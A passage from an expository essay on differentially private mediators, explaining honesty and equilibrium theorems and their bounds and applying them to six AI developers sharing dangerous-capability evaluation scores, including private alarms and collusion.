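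1. Compare the advice with the best possible action. Because the advice is an η-approximate equilibrium, an honest and obedient player is never more than η below the best it could do against b:

   E_honest[u(a, b)] ≥ E_honest[u(best(b), b)] − η

   The player couldn't actually play best(b), because it doesn't see b. The action serves only as a yardstick.

2. Replace the honest report with the lie. The payoff u(best(b), b) depends on the mediator's messages only through b, the advice to the other players. Joint differential privacy limits how much the player's report can change the probabilities of b, so:

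   E_honest[u(best(b), b)] ≥ e^(−ε) × E_lie[u(best(b), b)] − Uδ

3. Simplify the factor e^(−ε). It is at least 1 − ε, and the payoff it multiplies is at most U, so it reduces that payoff by at most Uε:

   E_honest[u(best(b), b)] ≥ E_lie[u(best(b), b)] − Uε − Uδ

4. Bring in what the liar really does. The liar receives some advice a′ and responds with an action f(a′), where f can be any rule, such as "obey" or "do the opposite." No rule can beat the best reply:

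   E_lie[u(best(b), b)] ≥ E_lie[u(f(a′), b)]

   The right-hand side is the liar's expected payoff.

5. Allow for failure. With probability at most β, the mediator doesn't find an approximate equilibrium, and honesty could then cost the player as much as U. This adds at most Uβ.

These steps show that lying can raise a player's payoff by at most η + U(ε + β + δ). The same bound applies to refusing to report, because a refusal is one of the possible values of t′.

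In the beach example with noise, the mediator always finds an exact equilibrium, so η, β and δ are all zero. With U = 10 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's slack is 1. This is an upper limit, and the actual gain can be much smaller. Here it was 0.24, even though the two sides were almost exactly balanced, which is when a single report matters most.

Roth (2014), in *Private Equilibrium Computation Yields Truthful Mediators (Part 1)*, proves the same result for costs instead of payoffs. With costs between 0 and 1 and β = δ = 0, he gets a slack of 2ε + η. The difference comes only from a looser approximation of e^ε. Roth credits the Nash equilibrium version to Rogers and Roth's *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013).

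None of the five steps uses the number of players or the value of λ. The theorem would hold for two players if a mediator could meet its conditions with a small ε and a small η. Keeping both small is difficult when one player's type strongly affects what the others should do, because good advice to them then has to change with that player's report, and privacy forbids this. In a large game, the mediator can keep the other players' advice nearly the same whatever one player reports and still be close to an equilibrium.

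Theorem 1 assumes that the other players are honest and obedient, whereas McSherry and Talwar's guarantee holds even when all of them lie. If many developers send false reports, the mediator computes an equilibrium of the wrong game, and an honest developer may do badly by following the advice.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that lying leaves a developer worse off. With a public billboard, a developer whose score is 0.75 could report 0.55, read the published share, and then use its true score to decide what to do, losing almost nothing by lying. A small outside reason, such as a legal duty to be accurate, could be enough to make such a developer honest, but a small fear of leaks could also be enough to make it lie.

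### Weak and strong mediators

Theorem 1 requires a Nash equilibrium, and no one knows an efficient general method for finding one. Roth (2014), in *Private Equilibrium Computation Yields Truthful Mediators (Part 3)*, therefore uses correlated equilibria, which computers can find efficiently in any game. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator randomly draws a list of actions, one for each player, and tells each player only their own. A traffic light is an example. A driver who sees green can infer that the cross traffic has red, so it makes sense to go, and a driver who sees red has good reason to stop. Following the advice is a player's best choice given what they can infer from it, but it might not be if they knew everything the mediator knows.

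Theorem 2 of Kearns and colleagues covers this case for a strong mediator, which can verify the type of anyone who takes part. Players may still stay out or ignore the advice, but those who take part can't lie about their type. If the mediator satisfies (ε, δ)-joint differential privacy and finds an η-approximate correlated equilibrium with probability at least 1 − β, taking part and following the advice is the best choice up to the same slack, η + U(ε + β + δ).

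The proof only has to bound the gain from two kinds of deviation. A player that takes part and then disobeys gains at most η, by the definition of the equilibrium. A player that stays out receives no advice and must choose a fixed action. That action would gain at most η if the others received the same advice as when the player takes part. Staying out can change their advice only slightly, which adds at most U(ε + δ). The possibility of failure adds Uβ, as before.

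Kearns and colleagues show that a suitable strong mediator exists for every large game. They suggest that strong mediators are realistic in financial markets, where a firm may face legal penalties for misrepresenting itself, and in organ matching, where a hospital can test a patient's blood type. A strong mediator for AI developers would need a way to check evaluation results.

Known results for weak mediators cover fewer games. Kearns and colleagues build one for large congestion games, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others use the same roads or other facilities. Cummings and colleagues extend this to large aggregative games, in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and a short numerical summary of what everyone does. The choice between releasing and waiting would be such a game if there were many developers and each cared only about how many rivals released.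 Cummings and colleagues' mediator can also steer players towards a chosen goal, such as an approximate equilibrium with close to the fewest possible releases. In 2015 Kearns and colleagues left open whether weak mediators exist for all large games.

### Lying and then disobeying

Although nobody gains by disobeying a correlated equilibrium, Kearns and colleagues show with a two-player game that it isn't enough for a weak mediator.

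Player 1 goes to the beach or the mountains and gets the same payoff whatever happens. Player 2 gets 0.5 for going to the beach, and another 1 for being in the same place as player 1 if it is social, or in the other place if it is antisocial.

The mediator tosses a fair coin to decide where to send player 1. If player 2 reports that it is social, the mediator always sends it to the beach. If player 2 reports that it is antisocial, the mediator sends it wherever player 1 isn't going. In both cases, the advice is an exact correlated equilibrium for the reported type. Player 2's report has no effect on player 1's advice, so ε = 0.

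A player 2 that is really social has four options:

| Report | Response to advice | Payoff if player 1 is at the beach | Payoff if player 1 is in the mountains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Obeys | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Honest | Disobeys | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lies | Obeys | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lies | Disobeys | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

Player 2 does worse if it only lies or only disobeys. But if it claims to be antisocial and then does the opposite of what the mediator suggests, it always ends up with player 1 and earns 5/4 on average, compared with 1 for honesty. Combining the two deviations therefore gains 0.25, even though every term in the slack is zero.

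The proof of Theorem 1 fails at step 1 in this game. An honest player 2 doesn't know where player 1 is, so its best choice is to go to the beach, but this is much worse than the best reply to player 1's actual location. If player 2 reports falsely, the advice it gets reveals that location. In a Nash equilibrium of the kind in Theorem 1, the advice would already be close to the best reply, so learning more about the other players would barely help.

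Adding more players doesn't solve this problem. Kearns and colleagues get the same result when they replace player 1 with a large, odd number of such players and have player 2 care about matching or avoiding the majority.

A mediator for AI developers could have this weakness if it used a lottery to stagger releases. Suppose it gave low-scoring developers launch dates that avoided their rivals' launches. A high-scoring developer could report a low score, infer from its assigned date when its rivals planned to launch, and then launch just before them.

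### Why honesty is only nearly the best choice

A mediator can make honest reporting exactly optimal by ignoring all the reports, but then its advice is useless. Kearns and colleagues show that a mediator can't always give exact equilibrium advice and also remove every reason to lie.

In their example, player 1 prefers either the beach or the mountains and gets 1 for going to the one it prefers. It loses a small amount, say 0.01, if player 2 goes to the same place. Player 2 gets 0.01 for being where player 1 is. The only exact equilibrium is for player 1 to go to its favourite place and for player 2 to follow. A mediator that computes this equilibrium has to send player 2 wherever player 1 says it wants to go. So player 1 names the wrong place, goes to its favourite alone and saves 0.01.

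Each player's action changes the other's payoff by at most 0.01, so the gain is tiny but not zero. A strong mediator has a similar problem when many players split evenly between the two places and one more player wants to join the larger group. Players can't lie about their preferences, but one can still tip the balance by staying out.

Someone with more power than a mediator can make honesty exactly the best choice. Nissim and colleagues do this by choosing randomly between two procedures. Most of the time, a differentially private procedure picks a good outcome, and a person gains less than 2ε by lying. Occasionally, a second procedure picks an outcome at random and forces each person to act as if their report were true, so lying leaves them worse off.

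In one of their examples, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes, which each worker values at 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In the occasional procedure, the government picks a random pair of programmes and puts each worker in the one the worker claimed to prefer. Anyone who lied about the order of those two ends up in the one they value less, and loses at least 1/3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair has a 1/3 chance of selection, so a liar loses at least 1/9 on average whenever the government uses this procedure. If ε is 0.005, a liar gains less than 0.01 in the main procedure, so using the occasional procedure 9% of the time is enough to make honesty strictly best.

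Doing the same with AI developers would sometimes require making a company act as if its report were true. Developer D, which falsely reported 0.75, would have to delay its launch as if its model were dangerous. A mediator that can only give advice can't force that delay. Pai and Roth report that payments can also make some private mechanisms exactly truthful, but the mediators in these theorems can't charge or pay anyone.

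### Honesty without agreed odds

Economists usually study players who don't know one another's types by assuming a common prior, a probability distribution over types that everyone knows and accepts. Each player then does what is best on average under that distribution. The revelation principle shows that, with a common prior, a weak mediator can make honesty exactly optimal in any finite game, large or small. But if players disagree about the prior, or the mediator has it wrong, honesty may no longer be the best choice.

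Theorems 1 and 2 need no prior over players' types. The proof of Theorem 1 holds for any true type, any reports from the others and any lie, and never averages over types. This gives an approximate ex-post equilibrium, which means that honesty and obedience are nearly the best choice for every combination of types. Even a player that knew everyone else's type beforehand could expect to gain no more than the slack by changing its plan. The guarantee does average over the mediator's random choices, so a player may sometimes be unlucky with the noise. Kearns and colleagues (2013) stated the result only for players with a common prior, though it held for every such prior.

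Roth notes that ex-post equilibria are extremely rare in ordinary games. Without a mediator, a developer deciding whether to release would need to know how many rivals had dangerous models, and no single plan would suit every case. The mediator adapts its advice to the actual reports, so "report honestly and follow the advice" can be a good plan in all cases.

A guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior suits AI developers because they would find it hard to agree on a prior. Capabilities can change as sharply between models as they did between Astra and its predecessor, so past scores can be a poor guide to how likely each new result is. Each company's private tests also give it a different view of what its rivals are likely to find.

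## How does the mediator compute its advice, and how many players does it need?

The honesty theorems apply to any mediator whose advice is both jointly differentially private and close to an equilibrium. Kearns and colleagues give two ways to compute such advice. In congestion games, the mediator simulates players who take turns improving their choices, and in other large games it simulates players who learn from experience. The real players only send one report before the simulation and receive one piece of advice after it.

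### Taking turns with noisy counts

A congestion game has m facilities, such as roads. Each player uses one or more of them, and its type determines which combinations it can use. Each facility has a loss between 0 and 1 that depends only on how many players use it. A player's total loss is the sum of the losses on the facilities it uses.

Suppose 1,000 developers must each launch in spring or autumn. Launches compete for attention, so the loss from each season is the share of developers who launch in it. A developer over the danger line loses another 0.3 by launching in spring, because it would have to rush its safeguards. This extra 0.3 acts as a third facility with a fixed loss.

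Without privacy, the mediator could give each simulated developer a starting season and let them take turns, with each one switching if this lowers its cost by at least some amount α. This process must stop because every switch lowers the game's potential, which can't fall below zero. The potential is the sum, over all facilities, of the losses a facility would have with one user, two users and so on up to its current number of users. When a developer switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that developer's cost, so it falls by at least α. The potential is never more than mn, so there can be at most mn/α switches. Once no developer can lower its cost by α or more by switching, the choices form an α-approximate Nash equilibrium.

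A player's decision depends on the others only through the number of users at each facility. The mediator can therefore protect privacy by adding noise to these counts:

1. It gives every simulated player a starting choice and sets up a noisy counter for each facility.
2. On its turn, a player calculates its costs from the noisy counts. It switches only if its apparent cost falls by at least α, which must be more than four times the largest likely error in the cost.
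3. The mediator updates the counters and moves on to the next player.
4. After enough turns for every possible switch, it advises each player to make the choice that player ended with. If any player has switched more often than the theory allows, the mediator stops and reports a failure.

The mediator keeps a noisy count for each facility using the binary mechanism, which divides the turns into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It adds noise once to the net change within each block. To get the count after turn 13, it sums the noisy totals for turns 1–8, 9–12 and 13. A switch belongs to only one block of each length, so even over a million turns it affects only about 20 noisy totals per facility. If the mediator instead added fresh noise to the full count after every turn, each switch would affect all the later counts, and the privacy loss would build up quickly.

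The amount of noise also depends on how many times one player might switch, and largeness limits this number. In the launch example, each switch by another developer changes the difference between the two seasons by 0.002. If α is 0.1 and we ignore the noise, a developer that has just switched won't want to switch back until at least 100 others have moved. The total number of switches is limited too, so no player can switch very often. Kearns and colleagues' bound is 4m²nσ/α² switches per player, where σ is the most that one extra user can change a facility's loss. When σ is 1/n, the n cancels. The noise needed to hide one player then grows only logarithmically with the number of players, so it becomes small compared with the counts.

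Because the counters are differentially private, the billboard lemma implies that the mediator's advice is jointly differentially private. The lemma applies because a player that knows its own type and starting choice could work out its final choice by replaying its turns against the counters' history. A failure message might reveal something about a player, but failures are rare enough that δ accounts for them.

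### Learning from noisy losses

Most large games have no potential, so players who take turns might keep cycling through the same actions. Kearns and colleagues therefore use no-regret learning, which works in any game. A player's regret is how much better it would have done on average by changing its past actions according to a fixed rule, such as "wait every time I released." No-regret learning gradually gives more probability to actions that have done well, so that regret approaches zero whatever the other players do. If every player learns this way, their play averaged over all rounds approaches a correlated equilibrium.

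With k actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the mediator proceeds as follows:

1. It starts every simulated player with equal probabilities for all k actions.
2. In each round, it calculates the expected loss of every action for every player, given the probabilities the others are using. The loss is 1 minus the payoff.
3. It adds separate Laplace noise to each of these losses.
4. It applies the learning rule to the noisy losses to get each player's probabilities for the next round.
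5. After T rounds, it picks one round at random and draws each player's advice from that player's probabilities in that round.

To see why this is private, suppose developer D changes its report. The other players' losses in the first round stay the same, because everyone starts with equal probabilities. From the second round on, D's probabilities might be completely different, but because the game is λ-large, this changes every other player's expected losses by at most λ. Noise proportional to λ can hide a change of this size.

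By the third round, the other players have started to react to D, but only through noisy losses whose effect on privacy the mediator has already counted. Each round therefore adds to the privacy loss only through the direct effect of D's latest probabilities. The mediator computes about nkT noisy losses in all, and the total privacy loss grows with the square root of that number. To keep the total within ε, the mediator sets the noise scale to λ√(8nkT log(1/δ))/ε.

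The proof for congestion games uses largeness to limit how often one player switches, while the proof for the learning algorithm uses it to limit how much one player's behaviour changes everyone else's losses.

Players can still learn from noisy losses because the noise is as often positive as negative, so its average over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But the scale of the noise grows in proportion to √T, which cancels this effect, so longer runs don't reduce the error the noise causes. The resulting equilibrium error η is about λk√n/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. When λ is 1/n, η is about k/(ε√n).

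### How the slack shrinks

The slack is roughly η + ε when payoffs run from 0 to 1. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes η larger. With a million players and two actions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, η is 0.2 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.5, η falls to 0.004, but ε adds 0.5 to the slack. The slack is smallest near ε = 0.045, where it is about 0.09.

In general, the best ε is about √k/n^(1/4). This is why the slack shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of players, although η shrinks with the square root at a fixed ε. Kearns and colleagues' bound, which includes a logarithm, is of order √(k log n)/n^(1/4). The following table applies it to two actions, without constants or further logarithms, and to a case where a developer's best and worst outcomes are $1 billion apart:

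| Number of players | Slack | Possible gain from lying or disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.21 | No guarantee |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | $660 million |
| 1 million | 0.17 | $170 million |
| 100 million | 0.06 | $60 million |

With six players, the slack is larger than the whole range of payoffs. By the same formula, ruling out the $200 million gain in the six-developer example would take about 420,000 players. These figures are probably optimistic, because several of the omitted constants are greater than 1. They also apply to a strong mediator, which can verify reports.

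For congestion games with m facilities and n players, where a weak mediator is enough, the slack is of order m^(3/4) × √(log n)/n^(1/4). With two facilities and a million players, this gives about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2. *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, which introduced the turn-taking algorithm, gives a better bound when each player uses only a few of many facilities. It replaces m^(3/4) with L × m^(1/4), where L is the most facilities that one player can use. If each player chooses one of 16 launch windows, this factor is 2 instead of 8, although the logarithms in that paper's bound are larger.

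More actions also weaken the guarantee. If a million players choose among 52 launch weeks instead of two options, the formula in the table gives a slack of 0.85. Kearns and colleagues have another algorithm whose error grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, if the number of possible types is limited. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of players, so it is impractical for the large groups that could benefit from it.

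All these figures are for λ of about 1/n. For other values, the slack in the learning algorithm is of order n^(1/4) × √(kλ log(1/λ)). If λ stays the same as players join, the bound gets worse. The slack approaches zero only if λ shrinks somewhat faster than 1/√n, so adding players doesn't eliminate it if each one keeps a substantial effect on the others.

### A limit on private equilibria

A better algorithm might need fewer players, but Kearns and colleagues prove a limit on how accurate private advice can be. They consider games with two actions and λ of order 1/n. If ε stays fixed and δ approaches zero as n grows, no jointly differentially private algorithm can guarantee an equilibrium error much smaller than 1/√(n log n). To prove this, they construct a game in which more accurate advice would reveal the players' secrets.

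In this game, each "data player" holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, and earns 1 by choosing the action that matches it. The other players, called "query players," answer questions about the bits, such as what share of all the data players belong to a particular subset and hold a 1. Each query player has only two actions, so about log n of them answer each question together, each supplying roughly one binary digit. Query players earn more for the correct digit, but their payoffs change gradually as the true share changes. One data player therefore changes a query player's payoff by at most 1/n, so the game remains large.

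In a sufficiently accurate equilibrium, data players almost always choose their own bits, and the query players' actions encode the answers. Anyone who sees all the advice to the query players can work out each answer to within 36η. Joint differential privacy requires this advice to reveal little about any one data player's bit. But if η were very small, an attacker could reconstruct almost all the bits from enough of the answers. Kearns and colleagues take this reconstruction result from earlier work on database attacks.

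The learning algorithm's η of about k/(ε√n) is already close to this limit when ε and k are fixed. In 2013, Kearns and colleagues had already described the algorithm's dependence on n as optimal. However, the limit applies to η, and the slack also includes ε. With a million players, 1/√(n log n) is about 0.0003, compared with a slack of 0.17 in the table. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a mediator that makes honesty nearly optimal with far fewer players. Cummings and colleagues point out that such a mediator might not need differential privacy, or even randomness, but they know of no other tool as general.

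### Which equilibrium results

Many games, like the beach game, have several equilibria, and neither of Kearns and colleagues' algorithms lets the mediator choose among them. A game between AI developers might have one equilibrium in which most of them wait and another in which most release. Even if every developer reported honestly and followed the advice, the mediator might lead them to the more dangerous one.

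The mediator also can't generally guarantee high welfare, meaning a high sum of the players' payoffs. Kearns and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Barman and Ligett that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for games in general can find an approximate correlated equilibrium and guarantee any non-trivial level of welfare.

In a congestion game whose losses rise linearly with the number of users, even the worst equilibrium has a total loss of at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* notes that the ratio is nearly the same for approximate equilibria. Without a mediator, players have to guess one another's types, and the ratio can be arbitrarily large if those types are correlated. A mediator can improve welfare considerably in these games by leading players to an equilibrium that fits their true types.

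But this measure of welfare includes only the players in the developers' game, not members of the public who might suffer from a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An equilibrium with many dangerous releases could score well if the developers earned enough from it and bore little of the harm.

### Aggregative games

Cummings and colleagues' mediator can choose among equilibria in aggregative games, where payoffs depend on a summary of everyone's behaviour. This summary can consist of several numbers, d in all. The mediator's goal can be any total to which each player's action contributes separately, such as the number of releases.

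The mediator divides the possible values of the d numbers into a grid. For each point on the grid, it works out which actions would be nearly best for each player if everyone expected those values. It then checks whether players who chose only from these actions could produce the expected values. If so, the point corresponds to an approximate equilibrium. The mediator selects the point that best meets its goal. The sparse vector mechanism adds noise to the checks so that the privacy loss depends on the one successful check it reports, however many others fail.

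The mediator must then find specific advice that produces the chosen values. Each simulated player keeps probabilities over its nearly best actions. The mediator repeatedly picks, with some noise, one of the d numbers that is far from its target, and the players adjust their probabilities to correct it. Finally, the mediator draws one action for each player. With many players, the totals are close to their expected values.

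If one player can change each of the d summary numbers by at most 1/n, the slack is of order √d/n^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. This shrinks faster with n than the n^(1/4) bounds do, and a weak mediator is enough. The main drawback is computing time, which grows exponentially with d. With 20 grid values for each number, three numbers require 8,000 checks and ten require about 10 trillion.

When a single number describes everyone's behaviour, a simpler method reduces the slack to order 1/√n, again ignoring logarithms. The mediator looks for a share of releases that would actually occur if everyone expected it. Suppose that 58% of developers would release if they expected 50% to do so, but only 44% would if they expected 51%. No value on the grid then meets this condition. The mediator starts with everyone's best reply to 51% and switches players one at a time to their best reply to 50%. The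 share of releases rises from 44% to 58% in steps of at most 1/n, so it passes very close to 50%. At that point, every player's action is nearly the best reply to the actual share.

For groups of ordinary size, the constants can outweigh the faster rate. Cummings and colleagues set the spacing of this grid to 100 × √(1/n) × log(12n²) when the summary number lies between −1 and 1, and their equilibrium error is about ten times the spacing. Payoffs also run from −1 to 1, so the error bound becomes smaller than the whole range of payoffs only at around half a billion players. The constants were chosen for the proof and could be far from the best possible.

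Cummings and colleagues apply the main algorithm to a market in which a mediator advises traders and also sets prices. Each net purchase of a security raises its price by 1/s, where the mediator chooses s and the highest price is 1. A larger s encourages honest reports by giving each trader less influence on prices, but it exposes the mediator to a loss of up to s/16 per security. With a million traders and one security, s = 10,000 limits the loss to 625 and gives a slack of about 0.3, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Raising s to 100,000 reduces the slack to about 0.06 but increases the possible loss to 6,250.

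### Private matching

Hsu and colleagues' auction, in which buyers learn which goods they receive from noisy bid counts, also needs large numbers. If buyers' values run from 0 to 1, it can keep the average loss of value per buyer to α when each type of good has at least about 1/(α³ε) identical copies, ignoring constants and logarithms. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this is about 2,000 copies of each type. A government laboratory that used the method to assign a few testing slots to AI developers would have far fewer.

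The auction stops before every buyer has finished bidding, which makes the assignment slightly worse but limits how many bids each buyer makes. That limit reduces the noise the counts need, much as the limit on switches does in congestion games. The method also works when buyers want several goods, as long as the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of some goods never makes a buyer drop others whose prices haven't changed.

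Hsu and colleagues say their method gives up certain incentive properties to get a good assignment, so it keeps buyers' preferences private but comes with no proof that buyers would report them honestly.

### Newer work without a mediator

In Liu and colleagues' 2025 algorithm for networks of two-player interactions, each player repeatedly sends its neighbours a noisy version of its current probabilities and adjusts them in response to the messages it receives. A player with few neighbours is more sensitive to any one of them, so the algorithm pulls that player's probabilities more strongly towards an even split. In simulations with the same privacy budget, the amount players could gain by deviating fell as the network grew, but it did not fall under an older method.

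The theoretical bounds on error and privacy loss shrink slowly as the number of players grows. In the densest networks, both are of order (log n)^(2/3)/n^(4/27), which is about 0.74 for a million players, ignoring constants. In networks where each player has only a few neighbours, they are of order 1/(log n)^(1/3), or about 0.42 for a million players, and halving that figure would take 10^48 players. The privacy bounds apply to an eavesdropper who can read one player's messages, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of players whose messages the eavesdropper can read.

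The result also doesn't improve the n^(1/4) rate for honest reporting. The algorithm finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a player gains little by committing to a different action before hearing its advice. But a player might still gain by hearing the advice and then disobeying it, and the honesty theorems need an equilibrium that rules this out. Liu and colleagues also bound the error only on average, so a few players could have much stronger reasons to deviate than the rest.

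## What is left of the guarantee with six developers?

A mediator can hide one report among 1,000 players with very little noise, but with six developers each report makes up a sixth of the average, so the noise has to be large enough to hide a change of that size.

### A noisy average of six scores

The six true scores in the example average about 0.59. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise must have a scale of 1/(6 × 0.5), or about 0.33, which is also the average error. Almost a quarter of the time, the mediator would publish an average outside the possible range of 0 to 1.

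Suppose developers over the danger line should wait if the average is above 0.5, and everyone should release otherwise. The true average is above 0.5, but the published average falls below 0.5 often enough to make the advice wrong 39% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

In return for this loss of accuracy, the developers get only a weak guarantee of honesty. If the advice is otherwise perfect, Theorem 1 of Kearns and colleagues limits the gain from lying to ε times the largest possible payoff, which is $500 million here. Their proof replaces e^(−ε) with the slightly smaller 1 − ε, and without that simplification the limit is $393 million. Applying the privacy inequality both to the chance that an event happens and to the chance that it doesn't gives a tighter limit, because it shows that one report can change the event's probability by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). *Total Variation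 Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) calls the largest such change the total variation of a mechanism. At ε = 0.5, the maximum change is about 24 percentage points, worth $245 million on a stake of $1 billion. None of the three limits is low enough to rule out the $200 million lie.

The theorem rules out that lie only if ε is below 0.2, which raises the noise scale to 0.83, more than the true average. With the tighter limit, an ε of about 0.4 is enough, but the noise scale is still 0.41.

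These limits cover the worst possible lie, and D's is milder. Raising its score from 0.55 to 0.75 moves the average by 0.033, a tenth of the noise scale at ε = 0.5. That changes the chance of any published result by less than 5 percentage points, so D could gain at most $49 million. The noise might therefore deter D quite well, but only because it makes the average so uninformative that D's rivals have hardly any reason to act on it.

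The theorem also accounts for bad advice through β, the probability that the mediator fails to find an approximate equilibrium. If the advice is badly wrong whenever the published average is on the wrong side of 0.5, β is 0.39, which adds $390 million to the slack. Developers could then gain a lot by ignoring the advice, even if they had nothing to gain by lying.

With more developers and the same average score, the mediator can offer both a small ε and a usable result:

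| Developers | ε | Average error | Chance that the published average is on the wrong side of 0.5 | Limit on the gain from lying (theorem, β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 39% | $500 million |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 45% | $200 million |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 9% | $200 million |

Publishing one average would need a hundred developers, which is still many more than six. The general learning algorithm would need 420,000 players, because computing an equilibrium over many rounds takes much more noise.

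### An alarm for the first dangerous model

For safety, the most urgent question is whether any developer has crossed the danger line. A warning is most useful when only one has, because the others still have time to improve their safeguards. An average can hide a single high score. If one developer scores 0.9 and the other five score 0.2, the average is only 0.32.

Suppose the mediator sounds an alarm instead. In one situation, no developer has crossed the line. A second situation is the same except that A has crossed it. They differ by a single report, so privacy limits how well anyone can use the mediator's message to tell them apart. The alarm can fail by sounding when no developer has crossed the line, or by staying silent when A has.

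*Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) credits Wasserman and Zhou (2010) and Kairouz and colleagues (2015) with describing differential privacy through these two errors. No decision rule can make both of them rare when ε is small. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) gives the exact conditions. If f is the probability of a false alarm, m is the probability of a missed one, and δ is zero, then

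f + e^ε × m ≥ 1 and e^ε × f + m ≥ 1

Adding these two inequalities shows that f + m is at least 2/(1 + e^ε). The alarm's balanced accuracy is the average of its chances of being right in the two situations, which is 1 − (f + m)/2, so it can't exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 62% at ε = 0.5. The mediator can reach this limit by giving the true answer 62% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise.

The alarm could also accept more of one error to reduce the other, but the tradeoff is very poor. An alarm that catches a lone dangerous model 95% of the time must also sound at least 92% of the time when there is none. Limiting false alarms to 5% of the time means catching at most 8% of real cases. If developers initially saw a 10% chance that one of them had crossed the line and a 90% chance that none had, hearing the alarm could raise the 10% to only about 15%.

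As *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains, the limit applies to every mechanism that satisfies the definition, so better engineering can't overcome it, and some mechanisms fall short of it. For example, the mediator could count the developers over the line, add Laplace noise with scale 2, and sound the alarm if the result exceeds 0.5. This alarm has a balanced accuracy of 61%, and the best possible design would improve on that by only about one percentage point.

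Adding developers doesn't help either. With a million developers, "none" and "one" still differ by a single report, and the limit is still 62%. An average becomes more accurate as the group grows because each report affects it less, but an alarm for the first dangerous model only works if a single report can strongly affect it.

Joint differential privacy doesn't change this. It lets the mediator's message to A depend fully on A's report, but A already knows its own score. It still limits what the other five learn about A, even if they pool their messages. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, its rivals learned far more about OpenAI than such a mediator could have told them.

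The mediator can be more accurate when several developers cross the line together. When five reports change, the limit on accuracy uses 5ε instead of ε and rises to 92%. A noisy count with a cut-off of 2.5 can distinguish five crossings from none with 86% accuracy. But by then, most of the companies receiving the warning would already have dangerous models.

### Developers who lie together

Five false reports can have the same effect as five true ones. Each false report adds ε to the bound, so the guarantee against k developers who lie together is only as strong as the guarantee against one at kε.

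For three developers at ε = 0.5, this gives a combined ε of 1.5. Together they could change probabilities by up to 64 percentage points, compared with 24 for one developer. Reducing the combined ε to 0.2 would require ε = 0.067 for each developer, and the noise on the average of six scores would then have a scale of 2.5. With 100 developers, the scale would be 0.15.

D, E and F would have reason to collude, since all three are behind and could benefit if A, B and C waited. If each reports a score of 1, the average of the reports rises from 0.59 to 0.88. At ε = 0.5, this can change the chance of a given result by up to 35 percentage points, about seven times the effect of D's original lie.

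Three colluding participants would make up half of a group of six, but only a tiny minority of a group of a thousand, where the mediator can set ε low enough to allow for them. The Information reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already working together on a standards body. Nothing suggests that they would misreport together, but a coalition is much easier to organise among a few companies in regular contact.

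Theorem 1 also does not rule out collusion here, and adding noise would not change that. Two players in a Nash equilibrium might both gain by changing their actions together, so even if ε were zero, a group of developers might benefit by agreeing to ignore the mediator's advice.

### Raising ε

One reply is that an ε of 0.5 is too strict for such an important warning. At ε = 2.2, the alarm's balanced accuracy could reach 90%. But any increase in accuracy also makes a false report more valuable.

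Suppose nobody is over the line and D falsely claims to be. The chance of an alarm rises from f to 1 − m, which is an increase of 1 − f − m. This equals 2a − 1, where a is the alarm's balanced accuracy. If D would gain $200 million from an alarm that was certain to sound because of its lie, the best possible alarm at each ε has the following effect:

| ε | Highest balanced accuracy | Average gain from D's lie |
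|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | $20 million |
| 0.5 | 62% | $49 million |
| 1 | 73% | $92 million |
| 2.2 | 90% | $160 million |
| 5 | 99% | $197 million |

At ε = 5 the alarm is almost perfect, and D's gain is almost as large as with no privacy. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* likewise concludes that differential privacy can't provide strong protection at this level, because an attacker choosing between two possible inputs would almost never be wrong.

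The relation between accuracy and gain holds for any alarm that relies on reports nobody can check, whatever the type of noise and whether or not the mediator uses differential privacy. An alarm that responds to a true report that one developer has crossed the line must respond in the same way to a false one.

One argument for a larger ε is that the guarantee describes the worst case. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) discusses research that compares this worst case with the success of known attacks. In a privacy audit, for example, researchers run a mechanism on chosen pairs of inputs and estimate the probabilities of its outputs, which gives a lower bound on the true ε. If practical attacks do much worse than the theory allows, a larger ε may be acceptable.

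This argument is weaker for AI developers. The worst case assumes an observer who knows every report except one. Such an observer is hard to imagine for a database of a million patients, but easier to imagine for six companies that publish many of their results in system cards. A rival also doesn't need a sophisticated attack to learn that someone has crossed the line, because the alarm is meant to tell developers this.

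### Asking coarser questions

The mediator could ask for less detail and announce only whether at least three of the six developers are over the line. Suppose it again adds noise with scale 2 to the count, for ε = 0.5, and answers "yes" if the result is above 2.5:

| Developers over the line | Chance that the mediator answers "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 76% |
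| 5 | 86% |
| 6 | 91% |

The answer is fairly reliable when nearly all or none of the developers are above the threshold. In the example, exactly three of the six are, so the mediator gives the right answer only 61% of the time. If C reports 0.69 instead of 0.71, the chance of a "yes" falls to 39%.

A yes-or-no answer reveals less than an exact count, but one report can still change the answer when the count is close to the cut-off. With 1,000 developers, the count will often be hundreds away, so neither a single lie nor a little noise would change the answer. With six developers, the count can never be more than 3.5 from the cut-off.

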